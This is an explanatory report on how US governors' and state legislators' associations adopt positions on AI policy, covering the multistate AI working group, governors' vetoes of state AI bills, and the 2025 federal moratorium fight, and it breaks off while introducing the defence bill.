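# How the National Governors Association and state legislators' organisations work together, and apart, on AI policy

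## What the governors' and legislators' organisations are and how they take positions

The National Governors Association (NGA), the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) and the Council of State Governments (CSG) are national associations of American state officials. The NGA speaks for governors and NCSL for legislatures, while CSG includes officials from all three branches of state government. All three belong to what the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Public Officials Associations* calls the "Big Seven", the main associations of state and local officials.

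In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from enforcing their own artificial intelligence (AI) laws for ten years, and all three associations faced the question of whether federal law should override state AI laws. Governors and legislators both have reason to object. Whether they do so together, or at all, depends partly on each association's rules for taking public positions.

### Founding, members and early ties

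The NGA dates from 1908, and its members are the governors of 55 states, territories and commonwealths, according to the National Governors Association's *NGA Leadership* page. They elect a nine-person Executive Committee every year. According to the National Governors Association's *NGA Committees, Task Forces & Council of Governors*, that committee has authority over all policy issues and primary charge of federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. The chair passes from one party to the other each year. Articles that the governors adopted in the 1960s gave the party that did not hold the chair a majority on the Executive Committee. The 2025–26 committee fits that old rule. Surf Wiki's *National Governors Association* page lists five Democrats and four Republicans, including the chair, Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma.

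According to Delida's *CSG Celebrates 90 Years*, Henry Toll, a Colorado state senator, conceived CSG's predecessor, the American Legislators Association, in 1925, and a dozen or so legislators founded CSG at a hotel in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, in October 1933. Every governor sits on its governing board, along with two legislators from each state. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Council of State Governments* (2006), a governor is typically president and a legislator typically chairs the executive committee. The national chairs listed for 1940 to 2021 in CSG's *National Leaders Guide Officer Responsibilities* (2023) were all state legislators.

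The governors once depended on CSG for staff. In December 1966 they decided to open a Washington office, on a budget of up to $260,000 a year. Under the terms in the National Governors' Conference's *Official Papers, Special Interim Meeting* (1966), the new staff would serve governors only but work under CSG's administrative authority. (The NGA was then called the National Governors' Conference.)

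Kurtz's *The history of us* traces NCSL to three rival groups. The first was a wing of CSG that legislative staff had founded in 1948. Legislative leaders in larger states formed the second because they felt that governors dominated CSG and wanted a counterpart to the governors' own association. Rank-and-file legislators formed the third in the early 1960s. The three merged into NCSL on 1 January 1975, and CSG paid $500,000 to fund the new body's first six months.

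Tom Jensen, a Tennessee legislator who had helped lead the merger talks, spoke at the governors' annual meeting in New Orleans that June. The proceedings of the National Governors' Conference (1975) list him as the state legislatures' co-chair of the New Coalition, which also had co-chairs for cities and counties. From the late 1970s, governors and legislators set up separate Washington offices because each group wanted its own staff and lobbying agenda. The NGA and NCSL nonetheless share a street address there, 444 North Capitol Street.

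### How each association adopts a position

NCSL has the most formal procedure. Its positions take two forms. A policy directive is a broad standing statement, which a committee must review at least once every four years. A resolution is narrower, aimed for instance at a pending federal decision, and it expires at the next annual summit unless members reaffirm it. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *Summary of NCSL Policy Process* (2025) gives these steps:

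1. A legislator files the text at least 30 days before the annual business meeting, and NCSL posts it online at least 20 days before.
2. A standing committee debates it, with legislators from at least ten states present. Each state has one vote, which follows the majority of its appointed legislators in the room. Passage takes three-quarters of the states that answered the latest quorum call.
3. A text that passes the committee unanimously goes on a consent calendar. One that draws even a single no vote goes on a debate calendar, and any three member jurisdictions can move a text there from the consent list.
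4. The full business meeting votes, with at least 20 states present and the same three-quarters requirement.

States that pass or abstain still count in the total, so an abstention has the effect of a no. If 40 states answer the call, 30 must vote yes, and 11 can block the text. At the minimum quorum, 15 states are enough to commit the whole organisation. An NCSL position therefore shows broad agreement among the delegations present, but it is not a count of legislators across the country or a vote of the fifty legislatures.

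The rules also restrict what a position may contain. According to *Memorandum Regarding Proposed Amendments to NCSL Rules of Procedure* (Storey, 2026), written by NCSL's chief executive, policy directives and resolutions must address Congress, the administration or the federal courts. They must also be consistent with state sovereignty and with protection from "unwarranted federal preemption" (federal law overriding state law). NCSL's opposition to federal override of AI laws therefore follows partly from these rules, and a committee would find it hard to propose the reverse. A directive is also not the natural place to recommend a particular AI bill to the states. Lawmakers who wanted to share bill drafts have used a separate network, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group.

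Each committee collects its texts in a policy book for the summit. Four of the six policies in the National Conference of State Legislatures' *NCSL Standing Committee on Technology and Communications Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2025) concern AI. The main one, from Representative Angelo Puppolo of Massachusetts, opposes preemption and converts an earlier resolution into a directive. A resolution must be renewed every summer, whereas staff can cite a standing directive on the day a federal bill appears. The bylaws provide an emergency route for matters that no directive covers. Under the version proposed to members in Storey's *Memorandum Regarding Proposed Amendments to NCSL Bylaws* (2025), three-quarters of the legislators present and voting on the Executive Committee could adopt a position with the same force as one from the full meeting.

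The NGA works through its leadership. In February 2025, it set its federal priorities by resolution (National Governors Association, 2025). Three bipartisan task forces drew up lists, which the Executive Committee approved and sent to the full membership. The members' approval would direct staff to promote the priorities to Congress and the administration. The resolution states that governors want the federal government to act only within the powers the Constitution expressly gives it. It does not mention AI, and the nearest item is a line about "advancing technology innovation" in the economic development list.

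Governors have long sought consensus before taking positions. Under the articles of 1966, a resolution could reach the floor only if the Executive Committee unanimously recommended it or the conference unanimously agreed to take it up. Adoption then required the support of three-quarters of the governors. More recently, the NGA kept written policies on a range of subjects. The NGA's *Governors Adopt Policy Positions During NGA Winter Meeting* describes a meeting at which five committees amended or reaffirmed these policies. The NGA can also issue statements between meetings when governors agree. Its *NGA Library* includes a 2026 statement that reaffirmed state authority over elections after a White House executive order. On AI, the governors had no comparable agreed text to reaffirm in early 2025, and a statement against a president's AI policy would have needed support from governors of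 the president's own party.

The position of the Council of State Governments (CSG) is less clear. Its strategic plan, *Forward!* (2021), says that CSG is not an advocacy organisation, but lists advocacy for the states' interests in the federal system among the things officials look to it for. CSG's officers must carry out resolutions that the membership approves, present them to the appropriate institutions, and protect CSG's standing as a neutral convener. The regional branches have their own procedures. According to CSG East's *Current Resolutions*, the eastern conference as a whole must adopt its resolutions, which lapse after three years. At CSG West, individual policy programmes can pass resolutions without the executive committee's approval. CSG could therefore pass a resolution on AI, but it does not lobby and its board includes governors and legislators of both parties, so it has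 little reason to rush into a dispute between them or with Washington.

When NCSL objects to a federal AI bill within days, it may be applying a position its members agreed on the previous summer. When the NGA says nothing, its governors may disagree or may simply have no agreed position, and silence alone is not enough to tell which. Individual governors can still sign letters in their own names.

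Disputes that have little to do with AI have also strained the NGA's consensus. In July 2025 the Democratic governors Laura Kelly of Kansas and Tim Walz of Minnesota announced that they would leave, complaining that the association did not criticise the Trump administration. In October Gavin Newsom of California and JB Pritzker of Illinois threatened to leave too, over the deployment of the National Guard against governors' wishes, according to the encyclopedia article *National Governors Association*. In February 2026 Stitt and the Democratic vice chair, Wes Moore of Maryland, appeared together at the Economic Club of Washington, and by then National Journal's *Governors Defend NGA's Bipartisan Identity* (2026) treated the association's bipartisan character as something that needed defending.

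### CSG's research on state AI laws

CSG's main contribution on AI has been research. In November 2025 it published the third edition of its 50-State Scan, which counted 252 AI-related measures proposed in states and territories that year, according to StateScoop's *States are racing to legislate AI as the tech outpaces federal action* (2025). Government Technology's *On AI, States Generally Seek Innovation With Protection* (2025) reported that only 12 states had not yet enacted any AI legislation.

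CSG's figure of 252 depends heavily on what counts as an AI measure. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. About 20 of them had passed their legislatures or become law. It noted that other trackers put the year's total above 1,000. CSG's figure is better evidence that nearly every state was active than of how much regulation companies faced.

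CSG also compared states on seven "competitiveness indicators":

- AI legislation introduced to support development
- leading AI firms
- venture capital for start-ups
- data centres
- electricity generation
- cloud infrastructure
- the share of jobs that require AI skills

CSG's index counts AI legislation in a state's favour, which is a politically significant choice because supporters of preemption argue that a patchwork of state laws holds the industry back. CSG advised legislators to consider human oversight, consumer protection and the environmental impact of data centres. It also recommended that state lawmakers and their constituents decide the course of AI in their own states. That comes close to a position on preemption, but CSG presented it as a research finding and its members did not vote on it.

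### What governors and legislatures each control

A legislature writes the statutes. It can require AI companies to disclose information, give residents a right to sue, and set agencies' budgets for enforcing the rules. A governor can sign or veto a bill, and legislatures usually need a supermajority to override a veto. IAPP's *US state AI legislation*, a review by an association of privacy professionals, shows how much the governor's decision can matter. California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, failed because the governor vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, which covers similar ground, then went to that state's governor.

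Governors have more power to act alone on the government's own use of AI. They can issue executive orders telling agencies which tools to use and on what terms, and agencies can impose conditions on vendors through purchasing contracts. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* found that most states assign AI duties to task forces or to existing data and information officers. It placed only three states in its top category for leadership and governance. Utah, one of its examples, has an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a chief data and AI officer. AI use is common in government. Hooshidary, Canada and Clark, writing for NCSL, cite a survey in which 51% of federal, state and local government employees used an AI application daily or several times a week.

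Governors try to attract investment to the whole state and answer for how a law works once agencies apply it, so a governor can defend the state's right to regulate AI and still veto an AI bill that legislators may have spent two sessions on. Federal preemption would also affect governors and legislators unequally. A federal law that preempted state rules for private companies would take away the legislature's main tool but might leave the governor's control over state agencies largely intact.

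### Preemption, floors and ceilings

The Western Governors' Association's *Policy Resolution 2017-01* (2017) describes two ways federal law can override state law. If Congress shows that it means to occupy a whole field, federal law overrides all state law in that field. Otherwise, it overrides state law only to the extent that the two actually conflict.

To see how the variants differ, suppose a state requires every chatbot to tell users at the start of a conversation that they are talking to a machine, and to remind them every hour.

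Congress might then set a federal floor by requiring the opening notice nationwide and letting states ask for more, in which case the hourly reminder would stay in force. If Congress required the same notice but barred states from going further, it would set a ceiling, and the reminder could no longer be enforced. A company or a governor could call either law a "national standard", because both would give a notice to users in states that had no rule, but the consequences for a legislature would be very different. If Congress occupied the whole field of chatbot disclosure, even a state law identical to the federal one would be unenforceable.

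A moratorium stops states from enforcing their rules for a set period, without necessarily replacing them. The version Congress considered in 2025 would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Hung (2026) argues in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that this went beyond ordinary preemption, because it would have blocked state laws whether or not they conflicted with a federal requirement. Under such a moratorium, the invented state could not enforce the notice or the reminder, and its users might get no disclosure.

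A president's executive order cannot by itself override state law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws made under the Constitution, and an order to federal agencies is none of these. Agencies can sometimes override state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given them the power to do so. President Trump's December 2025 order therefore directed agencies to challenge state AI laws and seek a national framework. Unless a court, Congress or an agency with that power overrides the state's chatbot rule, the company must still give its users the hourly reminder.

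## How legislators organised on AI, and where governors resisted their bills, 2023 to early 2025

State legislators were coordinating AI bills two years before Congress considered blocking them. In May 2023 James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, told a reporter he planned to convene a group of lawmakers on AI. More than 60 legislators from over half the states began meeting that September. By October 2024 the group had more than 200 members from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*.

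The group grew out of work on data privacy. While helping to write Connecticut's 2022 privacy act, Maroney began comparing notes with Robert Rodriguez, a Democratic senator who was working on Colorado's. Maroney said they gained expertise and a sense of how bills were getting through other legislatures and whether companies could comply with them (IAPP, 2023). Technology companies had complained about a patchwork of state privacy laws. Maroney thought states could meet part of that complaint on AI by agreeing on definitions early, while each still wrote its own bill. Many members had no background in technology, so the group also studied laws that other states had passed.

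### How the group worked

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank with corporate and foundation funding, convened the meetings and did the administrative work. FPF formally announced the group that October and named a steering committee of eleven, chaired by Maroney (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Seven were Democratic legislators and three were Republican legislators, from Alaska, Florida and Texas. The eleventh was an official of California's privacy regulator, who was eligible because membership was open to legislators, their staff and any other state-level public official.

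The steering committee chose the topics, and the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) helped it find speakers. Sessions with outside experts alternated with closed ones for lawmakers and staff, and participants agreed not to disclose who had said what. FPF's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* explains that the group did not aim to advance particular policies. Individual members could release model bills, but this did not imply endorsement by other members, the steering committee or FPF.

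In practice the group spent time on specific bills. In January 2025 Bethany Abbate, speaking for the Software & Information Industry Association, briefed it on a model bill on high-risk AI, Connecticut's variation on it and a Texas bill (*Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, 2025). Abbate wanted narrower definitions, and wanted the companies using an AI system, not its developers, to have the duty to inform consumers. The same week a speaker from the privacy advocacy organisation EPIC discussed the Connecticut and Texas bills and asked for broad definitions without loopholes and a right for individuals to sue. EPIC (2025) states that the group had asked for its views on those two bills. Members were hearing from opposed interests on the same bills, which gives some support to FPF's description of itself as a neutral facilitator.

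The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group's main public statement was an open letter of 12 December 2024, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*. It said Congress would probably not act and set out three shared beliefs: state AI policy should rest on strong consumer privacy law, people should know when AI is making a consequential decision about their lives, and humans should be able to oversee systems that make important decisions or run critical infrastructure. The signatories promised draft model bills by early January and online sessions for comment. IAPP published the letter with the names of 62 legislators from 32 states. That is fewer than a third of the 200 lawmakers FPF had announced as members two months earlier, so the letter is better evidence of an active core than of agreement across the group.

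### The bill language that the states shared

Most of the connected bills covered AI used in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care. They aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in an automated system's results. They put separate duties on developers, who build the systems, and deployers, who use them.

The hardest drafting problem was how large a part AI must play in a decision before the law applies. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), a report by FPF staff, compares three thresholds. Suppose a bank uses software to rank loan applications. If the law covers any tool that "facilitates" a decision, industry objects that this might include the loan officer's spreadsheet. If it covers only a "controlling factor", the bank might avoid the law by having an employee approve every ranking without looking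 at it. Maroney's 2024 bill in Connecticut, SB 2, introduced a middle term, "substantial factor". Colorado then adopted it for AI output that assists in a consequential decision and can alter the outcome. According to the report, the compromise satisfied neither industry nor civil rights groups.

At least seven bills in 2024 used the phrase "high-risk artificial intelligence system", including those in Connecticut, Colorado and Virginia. Maroney's bill failed that year, but it became the model for Colorado's law. Members of the group could file a colleague's definitions in their own states without the group having to vote on a text.

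### FPF's withdrawal and the group's present state

Critics attacked the group mainly for that similarity. In January 2025 UnHerd described more than ten almost identical bills from its members and complained that a think tank with federal grants was coordinating them. Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the software company Palantir, argued in Fox News (2025) that FPF had nearly $5 million in federal commitments over three years and was bringing President Biden's AI agenda to the states after President Trump revoked it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, confronted FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media on 24 January.

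FPF left on 25 February. Polonetsky wrote that misperceptions about the group could damage FPF's reputation as non-partisan. He said that over 90% of FPF's funding came from the private sector, that no government grant had paid for its state work, and that FPF had played no role in the Texas bill. The bill's Republican sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, had worked on it with the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation.

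Senator Ted Cruz of Texas opened an investigation six weeks later, so his inquiry cannot have caused the exit. In his letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), Cruz pointed out that FPF had retitled a press release about two federal grants to remove its reference to Biden's executive order, and complained that FPF would not name group members beyond the steering committee. The committee's accompanying press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, called FPF a "key player" in creating the Texas bill.

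The critics were right about the shared language, which FPF staff had documented and Maroney had openly wanted. Their case about the money is much weaker. In his letter, Cruz asked whether the grants had influenced FPF's work in the states, but he did not show that any grant had paid for the group. Not all the criticism came from opponents of regulation. R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants* notes that consumer groups also disliked the bills, because companies could avoid some duties through "sufficient human review".

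In April 2025 Maroney said that the group was "on pause" and would continue with a new convener, according to Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* (2025). In May members told Privacy Daily that they were still working together, preparing a letter against the proposed federal moratorium. On 1 July three members said the group would meet the next day, and one of them, Representative Monique Priestley of Vermont, said it would discuss a formal structure, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). That plan is the latest reported activity under the group's own name, and it is unclear whether the group still meets.

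Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy has since opened a similar venue, the State AI Policy Forum, on 26 September 2025. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, describes invitation-only sessions for state legislators and staff, with a steering committee of legislators and the same kind of confidentiality as Maroney's group. The announcement calls the forum "inaugural" and does not present it as that group's successor. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* also calls it a new group that offers legislators "a fresh start". Princeton took over much of the earlier group's function, but no handover is documented.

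Some coordination also became partisan. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", which the New York assembly member Alex Bores founded in 2025. Its nine members, from seven states, were all Democrats. Bores said that he and his co-sponsor dropped a weakened section on outside audits from New York's RAISE Act partly because members in other states feared it would become the most that later bills could require. Three members of the chat, Priestley, Bores and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California, had signed the bipartisan letter of 2024. Priestley also belongs to an AI task force of twelve young lawmakers, which Future Caucus' *Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy* describes as working across party lines.

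### The NCSL task force

NCSL had its own bipartisan task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy, which produced a primer on state AI regulation in 2023. Pluribus News reported that several task force members, whom it did not name, also took part in the multistate working group.

Other overlaps between the group and NCSL involve named legislators. Angelo Puppolo of Massachusetts signed the December 2024 letter, and the following summer he sponsored NCSL's directive against preemption. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers tout states' agility in responding to AI's effects on labor market* (2026) reports that Maroney spoke on AI and employment at NCSL's 2026 summit in Chicago, alongside the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia. These are personal links, and FPF's account of the group describes no role for NCSL in running it.

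### Four governors and four bills

Rodriguez, Maroney and Michelle Maldonado, a Democratic delegate in Virginia, all sat on the steering committee and carried bills on high-risk AI in their own states. Colorado's governor signed Rodriguez's bill with misgivings, Connecticut's threatened to veto Maroney's, and Virginia's vetoed Maldonado's. California's dispute was over a different kind of bill. Three of the four governors were Democrats resisting bills by Democrats, so party does not explain much of the conflict. In Colorado, Connecticut and California, the dispute ended in a narrower law that the governor, or a panel he had set up, helped to shape.

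Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Rodriguez's SB 24-205 in May 2024 while expressing "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). In his signing statement, Polis worried about the burden on a young industry and about separate rules in every state. He also objected that the law covered discriminatory results regardless of intent. Rodriguez agreed that the law needed work, and in June 2024 he joined Polis and the state's attorney general in publicly committing to revise it.

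Attempts to amend Colorado's 2024 AI act failed in the 2025 session, and Polis convened a work group that autumn. The AI company xAI later sued, the US Justice Department intervened on its side, and on 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the law. Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, which McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026) traces to the work group's recommendations. Polis signed it on 14 May, weeks before the 2024 act was due to take effect, so the earlier act never will (Morrison Foerster, 2026). MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026) reports the announcement, which called the new law "a big step in the right direction".

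The replacement for Colorado's AI Act removes the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. Companies must still make disclosures and keep records when they build or use AI for consequential decisions, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

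**Connecticut.** Governor Ned Lamont signed Maroney's 2023 bill on the government's own use of AI but opposed SB 2, which would have regulated private companies. He feared that it would stifle innovation and did not want Connecticut to move ahead of other states. The Senate passed versions in 2024 and 2025, but both times the House speaker, Matt Ritter, declined to call a vote after Lamont threatened a veto, according to Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?*. In 2025 Lamont also had his own AI bill before the legislature, and Maroney said that spring that he hoped for "a middle ground".

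In 2026 Lamont, Maroney and Attorney General William Tong agreed on SB 5, which they wrote together, according to Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists provisions on companion chatbots, hiring tools and whistleblowers at advanced AI developers, which take effect between October 2026 and January 2028. Maroney gave up much of the earlier approach. The employment rules require disclosure but no risk assessments, and the law does not address algorithmic discrimination (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026).

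**Virginia.** The legislature passed Maldonado's HB 2094 in February 2025. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA State AI & Privacy Update #4* (2025) called the bill "full of loopholes". Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March, arguing that the state would lose jobs and investment, that start-ups without large legal departments would find compliance hardest, and that existing law already protected consumers. Speaking about the federal moratorium in May, Maldonado told Privacy Daily that states have a responsibility to fill gaps in federal law.

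HB 2094 never became law. By autumn 2026 Virginia had a new governor. *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (Sloan, 2026) lists the new governor among those who had recently issued executive orders or taken other steps to set AI standards. In Texas, Capriglione cut back his own bill in March 2025 without a veto, and the reduced version took effect in January 2026.

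California Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was a safety bill that had little to do with hiring or lending. Wiener was not on the steering committee and did not sign its letter. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (2024), a critical commentary, called SB 1047 the most ambitious AI regulation yet proposed in the US. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, not on whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Wiener answered that the veto left companies free of binding restrictions as they built an extremely powerful technology.

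Newsom asked for expert advice, and the resulting working group released a draft framework on 18 March 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (2025). That September he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. Other California requirements that began in 2026 include disclosing information about training data and providing ways to detect AI-generated content, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

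### The governors' association in the same years

Each of these governors decided alone. The NGA was informing states about AI, and its documented work in this period did not take sides on such bills. Its January 2024 *State Resource List* collected federal guidance, congressional proposals and examples of what state executive branches were doing. In summer 2025 the NGA helped organise a conference on AI in public services with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and several other bodies. More than 120 policymakers, researchers and government leaders attended, according to the Princeton center's *The Promise of "Public AI"*.

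Princeton's centre opened its legislators' forum soon afterwards, but sharing a host does not by itself link the two organisations' members. There is no documented formal tie between the NGA and the multistate working group, and FPF's descriptions of the group do not mention the NGA. A governor's aide could have attended as a state official, but the group's full membership is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether any did.

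## The federal attempts to block state AI laws in 2025, and who signed against them

Governors had vetoed or cut back several of their legislatures' AI bills, but in 2025 both faced federal attempts to override state AI laws. In May, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on those laws into a budget bill. In November, the House majority leader tried to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence authorisation bill, and in December President Trump signed an executive order against them. NCSL and CSG publicly opposed the moratorium and the order. There is no known NGA statement for or against any of the three measures, although individual governors took public positions on both sides.

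### The moratorium in the budget bill

The House put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, its package of tax and spending cuts. On 21 May, the day before the House passed the bill, an NCSL legislative director explained the text to a Vermont committee. *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures* (Tabin, 2025) listed the laws states could still enforce: those that made AI easier to deploy, those that treated AI like any comparable technology, and those with criminal penalties, such as laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. Tabin thought the moratorium still threatened rules on algorithmic bias, disclosure, deepfakes and scams, and even protections against the noise and energy costs of data centres.

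The ban's exact reach was unclear. Steve Elkins, a Democratic representative in Minnesota, told IAPP that it would probably override parts of the state's privacy law, which covers automated profiling but does not contain the term "artificial intelligence". Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator who had led that state's work on privacy, thought the ban would not affect existing privacy laws.

Under the Senate version, states that kept enforcing their AI laws would lose access to federal broadband funds, according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. Tying the ban to funding helped it survive the Byrd Rule, a Senate restriction that limits budget bills of this kind to budgetary matters. The office of Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, had predicted that the rule would remove the moratorium. But on 27 June the Senate parliamentarian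 allowed it, provided that its conditions applied only to $500 million in AI grants, as Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* reported.

Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn shortened the freeze to five years. They also exempted laws on children's online safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name and likeness, according to CIO Dive. The compromise gained little support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

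### What the associations wrote

NCSL objected before the House voted. It called the moratorium a significant overreach in a letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, announced on 14 May, and argued that in AI "legislative flexibility is essential" (NCSL, 2025). Its staff already had a position to apply because, as Tabin told the Vermont committee, NCSL's members had unanimously approved a resolution on AI the previous August. The resolution asked Congress to consult the states, and NCSL maintained that federal law should set a baseline of rights and safety protections that states could exceed.

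NCSL's Executive Committee and its president, Utah state senator Wayne Harper, sent a second letter to every US senator in June. They asked the Senate to reject the provision and objected to its link with broadband money. NCSL (2025) summarised their alternative as direct talks with state leaders "without coercion or federal overreach".

Two days later, on 26 June, six other associations sent a joint letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress. They were CSG and the national associations of counties, cities, mayors, city and county managers, and the chief information officers who run technology for state governments (NASCIO). They warned that tying federal funds to the moratorium would penalise rural and underserved places in particular. They asked Congress to remove the moratorium from the bill and to oppose "any future attempts" to preempt states and localities on AI (NASCIO, 2025).

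Taken literally, that last demand would rule out any federal ceiling, however protective, and even a narrow law overriding a handful of state rules. It was a strong commitment for CSG, which says it does not advocate. CSG had already taken a side by May, when Tabin listed it among the moratorium's opponents. Its chief executive, David Adkins, signed the June letter, but his signature does not show that the governors on CSG's board agreed with it.

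NCSL gave no public reason for not signing the joint letter. Disagreement is unlikely to have been the reason, because its officers had asked the Senate for the same result that week.

### The legislators' own letters

Members of the multistate working group were also writing to Congress. In May, Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic senator in Maryland, told Privacy Daily that she was contacting Republicans who had signed the group's December 2024 letter, hoping they would sign a new one against the moratorium.

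Hester and seven other legislators, including Maroney, Rodriguez, Maldonado and Priestley, soon published an open letter with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. By 19 May, Hester and Marcus (2025) had also published an adapted version, *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees*. All eight legislators were Democrats, so if this was the letter Hester had described, the search for Republican signatures had failed.

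The main argument for the moratorium was that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues replied in their letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, that there was no coherent federal law to take the place of state laws, so the alternative was almost no lasting AI law. They also argued that the moratorium probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. This argument was weaker, because Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, and they themselves predicted years of lawsuits on that question.

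Many Republicans were among the 260 state lawmakers, from all 50 states, who wrote separately to Congress on 3 June that the moratorium "threatens to halt a broad array of laws". MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, counted 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. The lead signers were Brandon Guffey, a Republican representative in South Carolina, and Liz Larson, the Democratic leader in South Dakota's Senate.

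Advocacy groups organised the letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington non-profit that works on AI policy, coordinated it. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* also names Common Sense, Encode, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition. MLex reported that at least one prominent member of the multistate working group, Maldonado, signed the letter. The working group itself does not appear among the organisers.

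The 260 signers were under 4% of the roughly 7,400 state legislators in the United States, and they had signed at the invitation of groups that opposed the moratorium. The letter is good evidence that opposition crossed party lines in every part of the country, but not of what most legislators thought. Its organisers also did not reject all preemption. ARI's president, Brad Carson, saw room to debate overriding "a targeted set of state AI laws" once Congress had passed a federal framework. CSG and its co-signers took a less flexible position three weeks later.

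In late June ARI hosted a virtual press conference with eight Republican legislators from six states. Doug Fiefia of Utah, who had spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology". Guffey promised that if the moratorium passed, South Carolina would regulate AI just to challenge the moratorium in court.

### Seventeen governors against, and one in favour

On 27 June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to the Senate majority leader and the House speaker, both Republicans, asking them to strip the moratorium from the bill. The signers included Spencer Cox of Utah and Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma, who became NGA chair that summer. The Republican Governors Association publicised the letter.

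The Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of the bill and endorsed Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, but wrote that they "cannot support a provision that takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". They complained that states would have to wait for federal rules nobody had yet written, and that Congress was burying the change in a large bill without public debate.

The governors cited laws most Republicans could defend, such as Utah's requirement to disclose when someone is interacting with AI and Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people. The House text exempted laws with criminal penalties, so some of these rules might have remained enforceable. The governors' demand was narrower than CSG's because they asked Congress to remove this provision, but not to rule out preemption in future.

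Ten Republican governors did not sign, including those of Texas, Florida, Virginia and Indiana. Not signing did not necessarily mean supporting the moratorium, and Ron DeSantis of Florida publicly opposed federal preemption later in the year.

Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat who chaired the NGA until that summer, took the opposite view. His spokeswoman told CPR News that he was "supportive of pre-empting state law for several years" so that Congress could write a national solution, though ideally the pause would be shorter than ten years (*As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions*, 2025). Polis had held this view before Congress took up the idea. In his 2024 signing letter for Colorado's AI act, quoted by the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, he wrote that the federal government was better placed to handle the issue and should "limit and preempt" varied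 state requirements.

The Colorado legislators who wrote the law disagreed. Rodriguez signed the May open letter, and Representative Brianna Titone, another main sponsor, called the ten-year moratorium "crazy". Phil Weiser, the state's Democratic attorney general, wanted to delay the Colorado law but joined 39 other attorneys general in opposing the federal ban. After attempts to amend the law failed, a federal pause offered Polis a solution to a problem in his own state, but it would have stopped Rodriguez and Titone's law before it took effect.

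NASCIO later wrote that the associations had argued against the moratorium and "Congress agreed". The timing fits that account, but attorneys general, governors, legislators and advocacy groups all objected in the same few weeks, and several senators had doubts of their own, so nobody can tell from the vote how much any one letter mattered. The Republican governors had an advantage that the associations lacked, because they were writing to leaders of their own party about a bill they otherwise supported.

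### The defence bill

In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans were looking at putting preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this bill every year, so it is an attractive place to put measures that might fail alone.

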